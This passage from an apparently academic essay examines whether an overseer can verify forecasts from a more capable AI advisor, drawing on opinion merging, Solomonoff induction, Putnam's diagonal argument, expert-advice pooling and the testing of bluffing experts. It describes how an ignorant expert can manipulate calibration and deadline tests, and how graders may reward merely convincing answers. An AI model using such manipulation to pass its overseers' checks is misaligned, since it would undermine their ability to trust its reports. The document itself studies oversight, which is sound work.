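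*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) points out that *Q* can also stand for the process that produces the data. On that reading, an overseer who has not ruled out the truth will eventually forecast accurately, with or without an advisor. The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Pomatto and colleagues show that without this assumption, people can start with compatible opinions and disagree forever.

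### Why opinions merge

The proof uses the likelihood ratio *Z<sub>n</sub>*, the probability that the advisor gave to the outcomes so far divided by the probability that the overseer gave them. Under the overseer's probabilities, the expected value of this ratio after the next outcome equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Wealth that can never become negative converges in such a game, so *Z<sub>n</sub>* tends to a limit *Z*.

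Under absolute continuity, this limit fully describes how the two sets of probabilities differ. The advisor's probability for any event is then the overseer's average of *Z*, counting *Z* as zero wherever the event does not happen. The advisor therefore gives probability zero to the sequences on which *Z* is zero, and is certain that *Z* will be positive.

QuantEcon combines this with Bayes' rule to get a formula for the gap:

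*d<sub>n</sub>* = E<sub>*P*</sub>( |*Z* − *Z<sub>n</sub>*| given the first *n* outcomes ) / 2*Z<sub>n</sub>*

The numerator is the distance the overseer still expects the ratio to move. It shrinks to zero as the ratio settles, while the denominator approaches a positive number, so *d<sub>n</sub>* tends to zero. In the coin example, the ratio starts at 1 and will end at 100 if the coin is biased or 0 if it is fair. After 20 tosses it has reached 94, and the overseer expects it to move little from there.

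Absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for opinions to merge. Suppose the overseer gives probability zero to an event that the advisor considers possible. If the event occurs, the advisor's probability for it will approach one as the outcomes come in, while the overseer's will stay at zero. Pomatto and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary whenever the overseer gives positive probability to every finite run of outcomes.

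Opinions can be close and still fail this condition. Suppose the advisor is certain that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the overseer is certain that it is fair. Both consider every finite sequence of tosses possible, but the advisor is sure that the long-run share of heads will be two-thirds, and the overseer is sure that it will be one-half. Because both are certain, no number of tosses will change either opinion, so their forecasts for the next toss will always differ by one-sixth, and *d<sub>n</sub>* will always be 1.

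The data can still show that the advisor or the overseer is wrong. If the advisor is right, the overseer loses about 0.08 bits more per toss, and a bystander who had given each of them some chance of being right would soon side with the advisor. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, proves more generally that when two forecasters repeatedly issue forecasts for the whole future, either the data discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge.

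### An advantage that runs out

The likelihood ratio also measures how much better the advisor's forecasts have been than the overseer's. Log losses add up along a sequence, so the overseer's extra loss after *n* outcomes is exactly log<sub>2</sub> *Z<sub>n</sub>*. When the theorem applies, *Z<sub>n</sub>* tends to a positive, finite number, so the extra loss also tends to a finite number. If the advisor's probabilities are correct, its total advantage over an overseer who can do the updating is finite, and the amount still to be gained tends to zero.

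This supports part of the argument that valuable advice cannot be checked. In the coin example, hearing the advisor's forecast would save the overseer an average of 0.52 bits on the first toss, when the overseer has little reason to accept it. After the 30 tosses in the table, the overseer has excellent reason to accept the forecast, but hearing it would save only a few millionths of a bit on the next toss. The overseer can use the tosses to verify the claim, but also learns from them how to forecast without the advisor.

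That conclusion assumes that the overseer can work out the advisor's forecasts once they have heard its claim. Anyone can do this for a coin, but not for a large AI system that predicts the weather and cannot state its hypothesis in a form they could use. The overseer can still average the advisor's announced forecast with their own before each outcome, weighted by how well each has done so far. An overseer who starts the advisor at a weight of 0.01 will lose at most 6.64 bits more than the advisor in total. But this overseer needs to hear a new forecast every time, and will fall behind again if they stop listening. An advisor can therefore stay useful even after the overseer has come to trust it because of its record, provided that the overseer can score its forecasts but cannot reproduce them.

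### How slowly opinions can merge

The theorem gives no rate, which is why QuantEcon calls it qualitative. In simple cases, the overseer's initial doubt has surprisingly little effect. Lowering the initial probability of the claim about the coin from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of tosses needed to reach even odds from about 13 to about 38. A small difference between the hypotheses slows learning much more. If the advisor had claimed that the coin lands heads 51% of the time, each toss would yield about 0.0003 bits, and an overseer starting at one in a hundred would need about 23,000 tosses to reach even odds.

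People may also agree on the next outcome long before they agree on the whole future. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, one expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 1 percentage point, but *d<sub>n</sub>*, which measures their disagreement about the whole future, is still 0.23.

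Slow learning does little harm when the advisor's and overseer's forecasts differ little, but it can be disastrous when they agree on every outcome except the one that matters. Suppose an advisor is certain that a dam will hold for 999 days and fail on the thousandth, while the overseer's engineers think it is practically certain never to fail. The overseer gives the advisor's hypothesis a probability of 0.01. Both sides expect the dam to hold for the first 999 days, so when it does, the overseer learns almost nothing about who is right. On the last morning, the overseer's probability of failure is still only about 1%. If the dam then fails, the overseer suffers the whole extra loss of 6.6 bits in one day.

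The theorem's condition holds throughout this example, and after the failure the overseer and the advisor agree about the future. But the overseer needed the advice before the failure, when nothing in the advisor's record justified taking it. A limit on total log loss does not limit the harm from a single decision.

Opinions about a question can also fail to merge because the two parties never learn the answer. The likelihood ratio changes only when they give different probabilities to something they both observe. A driver could visit the same mechanic for decades without getting any evidence about whether the old brake pads needed replacing.

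### Agreeing about the reports but not the coin

Someone may also select the data before they reach the overseer. Suppose Charlie tosses a coin out of sight and reports results to Alice and Bob, who do not know how many times he has tossed it. They consider three hypotheses, and every result they hear is heads.

| Hypothesis | Alice at the start | Alice after many reports | Bob at the start | Bob after many reports |
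|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair, and Charlie reports every toss | 40% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| The coin always lands heads | 40% | 67% | 10% | 33% |
| The coin is fair, but Charlie reports only heads | 20% | 33% | 20% | 67% |

At first, Alice gives the next report a 20% chance of being tails and Bob gives it 35%. Each report of heads halves the odds of the first hypothesis against the other two. After ten reports of heads, Alice gives tails a 0.03% chance on the next report and Bob gives it 0.11%. Their opinions about the reports are merging, as the theorem guarantees.

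Their opinions about the coin do not merge. The two remaining hypotheses give the same probability to every report, so no report can change the odds between them. Alice will always think it twice as likely that the coin only lands heads as that Charlie is hiding the tails, and Bob will always think the reverse. If they could watch the next toss themselves, Alice would give heads a probability of 83% and Bob would give it 67%. If it landed tails, both would know that Charlie had been hiding results.

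Opinions merge only about what people observe, and the overseer of an AI advisor may not observe whether its answers are correct. Suppose human reviewers grade the advisor's answers but cannot tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing. The overseer and the advisor could come to agree perfectly about which answers will get high grades and still disagree about which are correct. Similarly, they could come to agree about the features of a body of text and still disagree about which of its statements are true.

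### Agreeing about the next observation

The theorem's conclusion is stronger than most decisions require. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had used merging to study whether players in a repeated game learn to predict one another. Players who care less about later payoffs do not need accurate opinions about the infinite future. Kalai and Lehrer (1992, published in a journal in 1994) therefore studied several senses of merging. Opinions merge weakly if, for any fixed number of future observations, the forecasts for those observations come to agree. Noguchi (2015) explains in *Merging with a set of probability measures* that this is equivalent to agreement in the long run about the next observation alone.

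An open-minded overseer may achieve only weak merging. Suppose the advisor knows that a coin lands heads exactly 65% of the time, while the overseer starts by thinking every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The overseer then gives any exact bias, including 65%, probability zero. The advisor is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 65%, so absolute continuity fails and *d<sub>n</sub>* stays at 1. But after 650 heads in 1,000 tosses, the overseer gives the next toss a 651/1,002 chance of heads, which is about 65% and matches the advisor's forecast closely enough for almost any practical purpose.

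Here, by contrast, the advisor's advantage on each new toss shrinks toward zero, but the total grows without limit. If 65% of tosses are heads, the overseer will have lost about 4.7 bits more than the advisor after 1,000 tosses and 9.7 after a million. The total grows so slowly that it would rarely justify paying for advice.

No overseer can be sure of even weak merging with every possible process. Suppose there are two possible outcomes at each step. Whatever forecasting method the overseer uses, there is a sequence in which the overseer never gives the actual next outcome more than a 50% chance, while an advisor who knew the sequence would always predict it correctly.

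Noguchi works out exactly which sets of processes a single prior can learn in this weak sense. A prior can learn a set if and only if one list of rules, possibly infinite, captures the regularities in all of its processes. Each rule sorts histories into a finite number of classes, and the chances of the next outcome must eventually be nearly the same for all histories in a class. One prior can therefore learn every coin with a fixed bias, and also every process in which the next outcome depends on a fixed number of previous ones. If the overseer can list the hypotheses, a simpler method is to give each one positive probability. The universal prior does this for every computable hypothesis.

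Two people are much less likely to agree if nobody arranges their priors to make agreement possible. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico imagine picking two people at random and showing them the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under a very broad definition of drawing priors at random, they find no chance that the two will come to agree even about the next digit. Real advisors and overseers do not get their opinions at random. They may share much of their education and data, and an overseer who understands an advisor's hypothesis can choose to give it some weight. But the result means we cannot safely assume that any two people who update properly will eventually agree.

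Blackwell and Dubins showed that the advisor gives probability zero to the data streams on which opinions fail to merge, but they did not describe those streams. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) use Martin-Löf randomness to describe the streams on which a form of weak merging occurs. Roughly, a stream is Martin-Löf random for an advisor's probabilities if it passes every statistical test of those probabilities that a computer program could carry out. If the advisor expects 90% heads, for example, the share of heads must approach 90%, and the tosses must contain no pattern that such a test would detect.

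Huttegger and colleagues' main theorem concerns an advisor whose probabilities are computable and who gives every finite run of outcomes a positive probability. Before each outcome, the advisor can calculate how much smaller it expects its own log loss to be than another forecaster's. They prove that a stream is Martin-Löf random for the advisor exactly when these expected advantages have a finite total against every computable forecaster who starts close enough. A forecaster is close enough if the advisor's expected total lead stays below some finite bound. The overseer in the first coin example qualifies, since the lead there is at most 6.64 bits. When the total is finite, the expected advantages shrink to zero, so forecasts for the next outcome converge. If the advisor's expected lead must also be computable, the theorem holds with a less demanding standard called Schnorr randomness.

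On this account, the overseer and the advisor can rely on coming to agree when the data obey every computable statistical law that the advisor's opinions imply. The overseer cannot tell from the record whether the data do so, because any finite record could be the start of a stream that obeys those laws or of one that does not.

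## Following the best advisor: universal prediction and its limits

An overseer's opinions merge with an advisor's only if the overseer has not ruled out anything the advisor considers possible. An overseer who knows little about the advisor can try to meet this condition by giving some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of this kind in 1964. Some supporters think it solves the problem of induction, the question of what justifies predicting the future from the past. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the mathematics and argues that no usable method can be universal in this sense.

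### Giving weight to every program

Suppose the outcomes form a sequence of zeros and ones, and the overseer has to give a probability for each digit after seeing the earlier digits. A hypothesis is a program that can calculate, for any finite sequence, the probability that the data will begin with it. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a computable measure. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so there is a list of all the computable measures, μ<sub>1</sub>, μ<sub>2</sub> and so on. The overseer gives the measure in position *i* a weight *w*(*i*) above zero, makes sure that the weights add up to at most one, and takes the weighted sum:

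ξ(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*(*i*) μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

The weights are a universal prior, and ξ is the universal mixture. After seeing a sequence *x*, the overseer's probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(*x*1) / ξ(*x*). This equals the average of all the measures' current forecasts, with more weight on those whose past forecasts were accurate.

Since ξ contains *w*(*i*) times μ<sub>*i*</sub>, any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under every measure in the list, so the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies to all of them. If a computable measure generates the data, the mixture's forecasts will converge to the correct probabilities with probability one.

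Nature may not be computable, but there is a second guarantee that does not depend on how the data arise. The mixture's regret against any predictor in the list, meaning its extra total log loss, is at most −log<sub>2</sub> *w*(*i*) on every finite sequence. The proof takes two lines:

ξ(*x*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*(*j*) μ<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) ≥ *w*(*i*) μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

regret = −log<sub>2</sub> ( ξ(*x*) / μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) ) ≤ −log<sub>2</sub> *w*(*i*)

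The first line holds because no term in the sum is negative. The second uses the fact that a forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. In the biased coin example, the advisor's claim had a weight of 0.01, which gives the limit of 6.64 bits.

This result lets the overseer treat the measures as rival forecasters instead of as theories about the world. Sterkenburg compares it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to prove that it will succeed if any method does. An AI advisor that runs on an ordinary computer and sees only the data that the overseer sees is in the list even if the world is not computable.

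### How long an advantage can last

The bound depends on the weight assigned to the advisor's method. One natural choice is to base the weights on program length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves Kraft's inequality: if no codeword in a code is the beginning of another, and each codeword of *l* bits counts for 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, the total is at most one. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An overseer who writes all the programs in such a code can therefore give a program of *k* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, and the regret against it is then at most *k* bits.

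So an advisor that takes *k* bits to describe can keep a total advantage of roughly *k* bits over this overseer. Suppose the description takes 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters of text) and the advisor gains 0.1 bits on each question, which is about the gain from correctly giving 68% chances instead of always saying 50%. With one question a day, the advantage could last 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The overseer will eventually forecast as well as the advisor, but too late for a government that needs the forecasts this decade.

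The time depends heavily on how often outcomes arrive. With 1,000 questions a day, the same advantage would run out within 100 days. But many AI advisors take far more than 10,000 bits to describe. Listing the parameters of a ten-billion-parameter neural network at 8 bits each takes 80 billion bits. With a million questions a day, an advantage of 0.1 bits per question could then last about 2,200 years.

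These figures are upper limits. The network may have a much shorter description, and the overseer will catch up sooner if a simpler program in the mixture forecasts almost as well. But the loss can also come in large amounts, as in the example of the dam. A limit of 10,000 bits allows a thousand disasters that the advisor was certain would happen and the overseer gave a chance of 1 in 1,024 each.

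### Putnam's diagonal argument

An overseer would also have to calculate the mixture, but an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no program can. Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam thought such a formula should eventually detect any computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no formula can meet both conditions.

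The proof takes any computable forecasting method and constructs a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the method before there are any data, and note the probability it gives to a 1.
2. If that probability is above one-half, make the first digit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Run the method on the digits so far, and choose the next digit by the same rule.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. The method never gives the actual next digit more than a 50% chance, so it loses at least one bit on every digit. An advisor who runs that program will predict every digit correctly and lose nothing.

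Suppose an overseer starts by thinking every bias of a coin equally likely. After seeing *n* digits, *m* of them 1s, the overseer assigns a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next digit being 1. The construction then begins as follows.

| Position | Overseer's probability of a 1 | Digit chosen | Overseer's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
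| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The digits alternate, which is easy to predict, but this overseer has considered only coins with a fixed bias and will never learn the pattern. If the overseer adds alternation to the list of hypotheses, they will learn this sequence, but the construction will then produce a different sequence that they cannot learn with the longer list.

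Since the universal mixture learns every computable sequence, it cannot be computable. The difficulty is in listing the computable measures. A program that listed them and nothing else would have to determine which programs always finish their calculations, and no program can do this.

In the discussion of merging, the advisor's total advantage was finite as long as the overseer had not ruled out what the advisor considered possible. Putnam's argument shows that a computable overseer always rules out some computable advisors. The overseer sees every outcome such an advisor sees, and lacks only the calculation that turns past outcomes into a forecast. An advisor with more computational ability can therefore keep predicting better than the overseer indefinitely, however much data the two share.

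One might object that we have no reason to expect nature to produce a sequence designed to defeat a particular overseer. Putnam gave the example of a law under which the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap similarly replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

The defeating sequences, however, are only slightly more complicated than the overseer's own method. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), points out that a program can generate one by running the method and reversing its predictions, which takes only a few extra instructions. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits must therefore itself take at least about *n* bits to describe. The result still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, because reversing a digit takes almost none. So an advisor with only slightly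 more computing power than the overseer can keep predicting better than the overseer indefinitely on some sequence. Legg also shows that simple predictors can do well on some very complicated sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however irregular its beginning.

An overseer with limited computing time can have trouble predicting even a sequence that wasn't designed to be difficult. Suppose each question gives the product of two large primes and asks whether the smaller one leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. An advisor who can factor the numbers will always be right, but an overseer who can't may see thousands of answers and still have to guess the next one.

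### The Solomonoff-Levin repair

Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous by expanding the list to include programs that sometimes run forever. No program can list exactly the programs that always finish, but a program can easily list all programs. The diagonal construction fails with this longer list, because a program that is supposed to contradict itself may never give an answer.

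Levin's list contains semi-computable measures. A program can approximate their probabilities with estimates that only rise toward the correct value, but it may be impossible to tell how far they still have to rise. The probabilities of the two possible next digits may also add up to less than the probability of the sequence so far, and the shortfall is the chance that the process stops producing digits. A mixture of everything in this longer list is itself semi-computable, so it belongs to the list. The probability it assigns to a sequence can be pictured as the chance that a computer will print that sequence when coin tosses supply its program. The tosses produce any particular program of *k* bits with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so shorter programs again get more weight.

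Sterkenburg shows that this does not meet weaker versions of both of Putnam's conditions, although it seems to. An overseer needs the probability of the next digit, which is the ratio of two sequence probabilities. As the estimates of both rise, their ratio can rise or fall, so the overseer cannot approximate it from below.

A version of the diagonal argument proves this. Suppose that the overseer could approximate the forecasts from below. The overseer could then build a sequence by adding 1s until the predictor's probability for another 1 rises above one-half, which must happen eventually because the predictor can learn the sequence of all 1s. The overseer would make the next digit 0 and repeat the process indefinitely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, because it gives a 1 a probability above one-half just before every 0. This contradicts the predictor's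 ability to learn every computable sequence.

The forecasts can be approximated by values that converge to them, but these values may rise and fall along the way. An overseer who used such an approximation would have to decide when to stop and act on the current value. If a program could make that decision, the result would be an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's argument defeats. If no program could, the overseer would have no procedure to follow. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar conflict for probabilities over sentences in the language of arithmetic, so it is not limited to sequences of digits.

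The longer list can also keep the universal predictor from learning a simple pattern. Suppose every second digit copies the digit before it. Most people would soon notice, but the predictor can fail to learn this if the other digits follow a particular kind of sequence that no program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this result from earlier work. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one solves the problem for patterns without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it also works for patterns that involve chance, but the question is open.

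### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a description depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. If the translators in both directions take about *c* bits, two overseers who use different machines will have total losses within about *c* bits of each other on every sequence. But *c* can be arbitrarily large. One machine might need 10,000 bits to describe an advisor that another can describe with a built-in command a few bits long. The estimate of 274 years therefore depends as much on the overseer's choice of machine as on the advisor.

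Two universal predictors can also disagree forever, even while their total losses stay close. Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of the Solomonoff-Levin kind, there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge. Suppose one predictor gives the actual outcome a 60% chance on odd-numbered days and 50% on even-numbered days, while the other does the reverse. Their total losses never differ by more than about 0.26 bits, but their forecasts are always ten percentage points apart.

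If a computable process generates the data, this kind of disagreement has probability zero. In practice, however, people can use only computable approximations to these predictors, and two approximations may keep disagreeing even when the process is computable.

Some researchers have described modern neural networks as approximations to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg points out that every computable forecasting method approximates some universal predictor, since one can choose a reference machine that makes this true. The description alone therefore gives an overseer no reason to trust a network's forecasts.

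### Following an advisor without reproducing it

Putnam thought scientists avoid the problem because they do not derive hypotheses from the data by formula. They consider the theories that people propose and use the first in line that fits all the data so far. If somebody eventually proposes a true computable theory, scientists will come to accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg replies that Carnap's methods could use the same proposals, since a Bayesian can also give weight to them. In both cases, someone else must produce the theories. This is an advantage for an overseer with advisors, who wants them to do work that the overseer cannot.

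An overseer who can average their own forecasts with one advisor's can do the same with a pool of *N* advisors. The overseer gives each advisor an initial weight of 1/*N*, uses the weighted average as the forecast, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each outcome. The earlier proof applies with *w*(*i*) = 1/*N*, so the overseer's total loss exceeds the best advisor's by at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits on every sequence. Sterkenburg derives this result in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* and explains prediction with expert advice, the branch of machine learning it comes from.

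For 1,000 advisors, the limit is about 10 bits, and doubling the number of advisors adds only one more. Ten bits is also about how much evidence it takes to rule out luck, since if 1,000 advisors answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one of them will get the first ten right. At one question a day, the overseer can trail the best advisor by 0.1 bits per question for only about 100 days. An overseer who had to learn to reproduce the 10,000-bit advisor might have trailed by that much for 274 years.

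The calculation is simple arithmetic on the announced forecasts, so the overseer can do it without knowing how the advisors work. The limit is the same whether an advisor is a neural network with a trillion parameters or a one-line formula. It also covers an advisor with private sources of information, which the universal mixture would not cover.

The difference is largest on the sequences from Putnam's argument. An overseer who forecasts alone loses at least one bit per digit forever. If one of the 1,000 advisors predicts the sequence perfectly, an overseer who consults them loses at most 10 bits in total. The overseer can verify from the record which advisor is reliable without acquiring its skill, so the argument that valuable advice cannot be checked fails in this case.

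This is consistent with Putnam's proof, which applies to methods that forecast from the past digits alone. But consulting a pool protects the overseer only from sequences that at least one advisor can predict, because the construction can also be applied to the overseer and a fixed pool of 1,000 computable advisors taken together. On the resulting sequence, the overseer loses at least *n* bits on the first *n* digits. Since the overseer is never more than 10 bits behind the best advisor, every advisor must lose at least *n* − 10 bits.

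### When the overseer cannot average

Copying whichever advisor has done best so far, instead of averaging the advice, can go badly wrong. Suppose one advisor always says yes, another always says no, and every outcome is the opposite of what the current leader says. An overseer who copies the leader is wrong every time, although one of the two advisors must be right at least half the time. A similar sequence of outcomes can make any fixed rule wrong every time if the rule has to answer yes or no outright.

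This matters because many decisions are all or nothing. A surgeon cannot perform 70% of an operation. The overseer can instead choose at random, with a 70% chance of operating, but the guarantee then holds only on average, and only if the outcomes do not depend on the random choices. Under one of the bounds that Sterkenburg reports, the overseer's expected error rate after *n* questions exceeds the best advisor's by at most √(*e*(2 ln *N* − 1)/*n*). With 1,000 advisors, that is about 6 percentage points after 10,000 questions, but 59 points after 100. A hospital that decides a hundred such cases a year would get very little assurance from this bound.

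### What a record has to include

The weights change only when the overseer learns the outcomes, so the record covers only questions whose answers became known.

A good record also gives only limited reason to trust an advisor. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these results to justify induction, but Sterkenburg concludes that they can justify only following the most successful method for now, not the method itself. Suppose an advisor has a lead of 500 bits over its only rival, then starts giving chances of 0.1% to things that happen, while the rival gives them 50%. Each failure reduces the lead by about 9 bits, so the overseer keeps mostly following the failing advisor for about 55 more questions. The guarantee still holds, because it only keeps the overseer's total loss within one bit of the better advisor's.

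The pool may also change, for example when a company releases a new AI model. In a follow-up paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz's justification needs a guarantee that holds for a growing pool. For log loss, the overseer can reserve some weight for newcomers, for example by giving the advisor in position *i* a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), and count each one's record only from its arrival. The limit on regret against the thousandth advisor is then about 20 bits instead of 10, a small increase given that the overseer doesn't need to know in advance who will join.

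The overseer still needs a good advisor in the pool, because the guarantee only limits how much worse the overseer does than the best one there. Adding an imaginary advisor who always says 50% ensures that the overseer does little worse than someone who knows nothing. But if none of the real advisors knows anything, no way of weighting their forecasts will make up for their ignorance.

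## Testing experts who may be bluffing

An overseer who follows the best advisor in a pool still needs at least one advisor who knows something, so testing the advisors first would help. But someone who wants a reputation for expertise may choose forecasts to pass the test instead of reporting what they know. Economists and statisticians study this problem with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob claims to know the probabilities of future events. Alice doesn't know them and wants to find out whether Bob does. If Bob is bluffing, he is a strategic expert, who may know nothing about the subject but knows how Alice will test him.

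A test is a rule that Alice fixes in advance for deciding, from Bob's forecasts and the outcomes, whether to reject him. She commits a type I error if she rejects an expert who honestly reports the true probabilities. A test is manipulable if Bob, without knowing those probabilities, can choose his forecasts, possibly at random, so that he is likely to pass whatever the outcomes are. Alice wants a test that is not manipulable and has a low risk of type I error.

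### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

One natural test is whether Bob is calibrated, meaning that events he forecasts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run, but so may one who doesn't. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

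The second forecaster still has to know that it rains on half of all days. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can do without even that knowledge, but only by randomizing. If Bob's method is predictable, it might rain whenever he says 50% or less and stay dry whenever he says more, as in Putnam's construction. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If he chooses partly at random, the weather cannot depend on a choice he has not yet made.

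Suppose Bob forecasts the chance of rain in multiples of 10%. He has said 40% on 30 days, and it rained on 15 of them instead of the expected 12. He has said 50% on another 30 days, and it rained on 12 of them instead of the expected 15. For tomorrow, he tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

| Tomorrow's weather | If Bob says 40% | If Bob says 50% | Average change in total error |
|---|---|---|---|
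| Rain | Excess grows from 3 to 3.6 | Shortfall shrinks from 3 to 2.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Excess shrinks from 3 to 2.6 | Shortfall grows from 3 to 3.5 | +0.05 |

Whatever the weather does, his total error grows by only 0.05 days on average, and a finer scale of forecasts would make it grow more slowly. Bob can always find a forecast with no error so far or a neighboring pair like this one, because it can only have rained too often on days he forecast 0% and too rarely on days he forecast 100%.

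*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a method of this kind must exist. The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather, perhaps at random. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could announce each day's probability of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. Rounding would add an error of at most 5 percentage points, and chance, over enough days, at most another 5. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.

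John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single strategy does equally well against all of them, if the game is finite and both players can randomize. This step would usually be a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because they said its result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the two first circulated it. Hart's proof also shows that *N*<sup>3</sup> days are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/*N*. An ignorant forecaster can therefore get within 10 percentage points in 1,000 days, but getting within 1 point could take a million days, or about 2,700 years.

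### Any test with a deadline

Replacing calibration with another test does not solve the problem if Alice has to reach a verdict by a fixed date. Suppose someone is about to draw a number from 1 to 20, and Bob claims to know the probability of each. Alice rejects him if the number drawn is the one he called least likely. The least likely of 20 numbers has a probability of at most 5%, so an honest expert has at least a 95% chance of passing. An ignorant Bob can pick a number at random and announce that it is slightly less likely than the other 19. Whatever number is drawn, there is a 5% chance that he picked it, so he also has a 95% chance of passing.

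The minimax argument extends this to other tests. The test can be treated as a game in which Nature chooses the true probabilities and Bob chooses what to announce, trying to maximize his chance of passing. If he knew Nature's choice, he could announce it, and a test that rejects the true probabilities at most 5% of the time would pass him at least 95% of the time. He therefore has a random strategy that does about as well against every choice Nature could make, including choices that make one particular sequence of outcomes certain. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that if Bob may announce any theory, no test that passes honest experts can discredit him within a given number of periods.

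This matters because Alice might hope to use a test to keep bluffers away. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, imagine that she pays Bob for announcing a theory but charges him a larger penalty if she rejects it. Suppose the reward is 10, the penalty is 50 and the test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true theory. An informed Bob expects to gain 7.5. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant Bob can expect about the same in every possible future, so he will accept the contract even if he is extremely pessimistic. If it is not manipulable, his worst case is certain rejection and a net loss of 40, which would deter a pessimist.

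### Testing and merging

Alice can do better if she is willing to wait indefinitely and can restrict what Bob may announce. Pomatto and colleagues show that the restriction she needs is closely related to the merging of opinions.

Pomatto and colleagues start from the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice. People who satisfy these axioms choose between bets as if they had assigned probabilities to the outcomes, and the paper calls this assignment an opinion. An opinion gives probability zero to any single endless sequence of outcomes, but it need not be countably additive. An opinion has the Blackwell-Dubins property if it merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it.

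If Bob may announce any opinion, he can manipulate every test that passes honest experts. If a test's risk of type I error is at most 5%, for example, he can bring his chance of passing as close to 95% as he likes. But if he must announce an opinion with the Blackwell-Dubins property, Alice has a test he cannot manipulate, however low she wants the risk of type I error to be. This contrast depends on the possibility of bluffing, because if Bob were sure to be honest, Alice could test any opinion by choosing an event it makes very unlikely and rejecting him if that event occurred.

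In the test behind the positive result, Alice picks an endless sequence in advance, such as heads on every toss of a coin. When Bob announces his opinion, she works out how long an opening run of heads must be before he gives it a probability below 5%. She rejects him if the tosses begin with a run that long.

| Bob's announced chance of heads on each toss | Opening run of heads that leads to rejection |
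|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

An honest expert has less than a 5% chance of failing. If Bob chooses at random among these four opinions, a run of 2,995 heads will expose him whichever he chose. Any bluff that draws on a finite list of opinions can likewise be exposed by some finite run of outcomes. The table also shows why a deadline would ruin the test. If Alice stopped after 365 tosses, Bob could announce 99.9% and be certain to pass.

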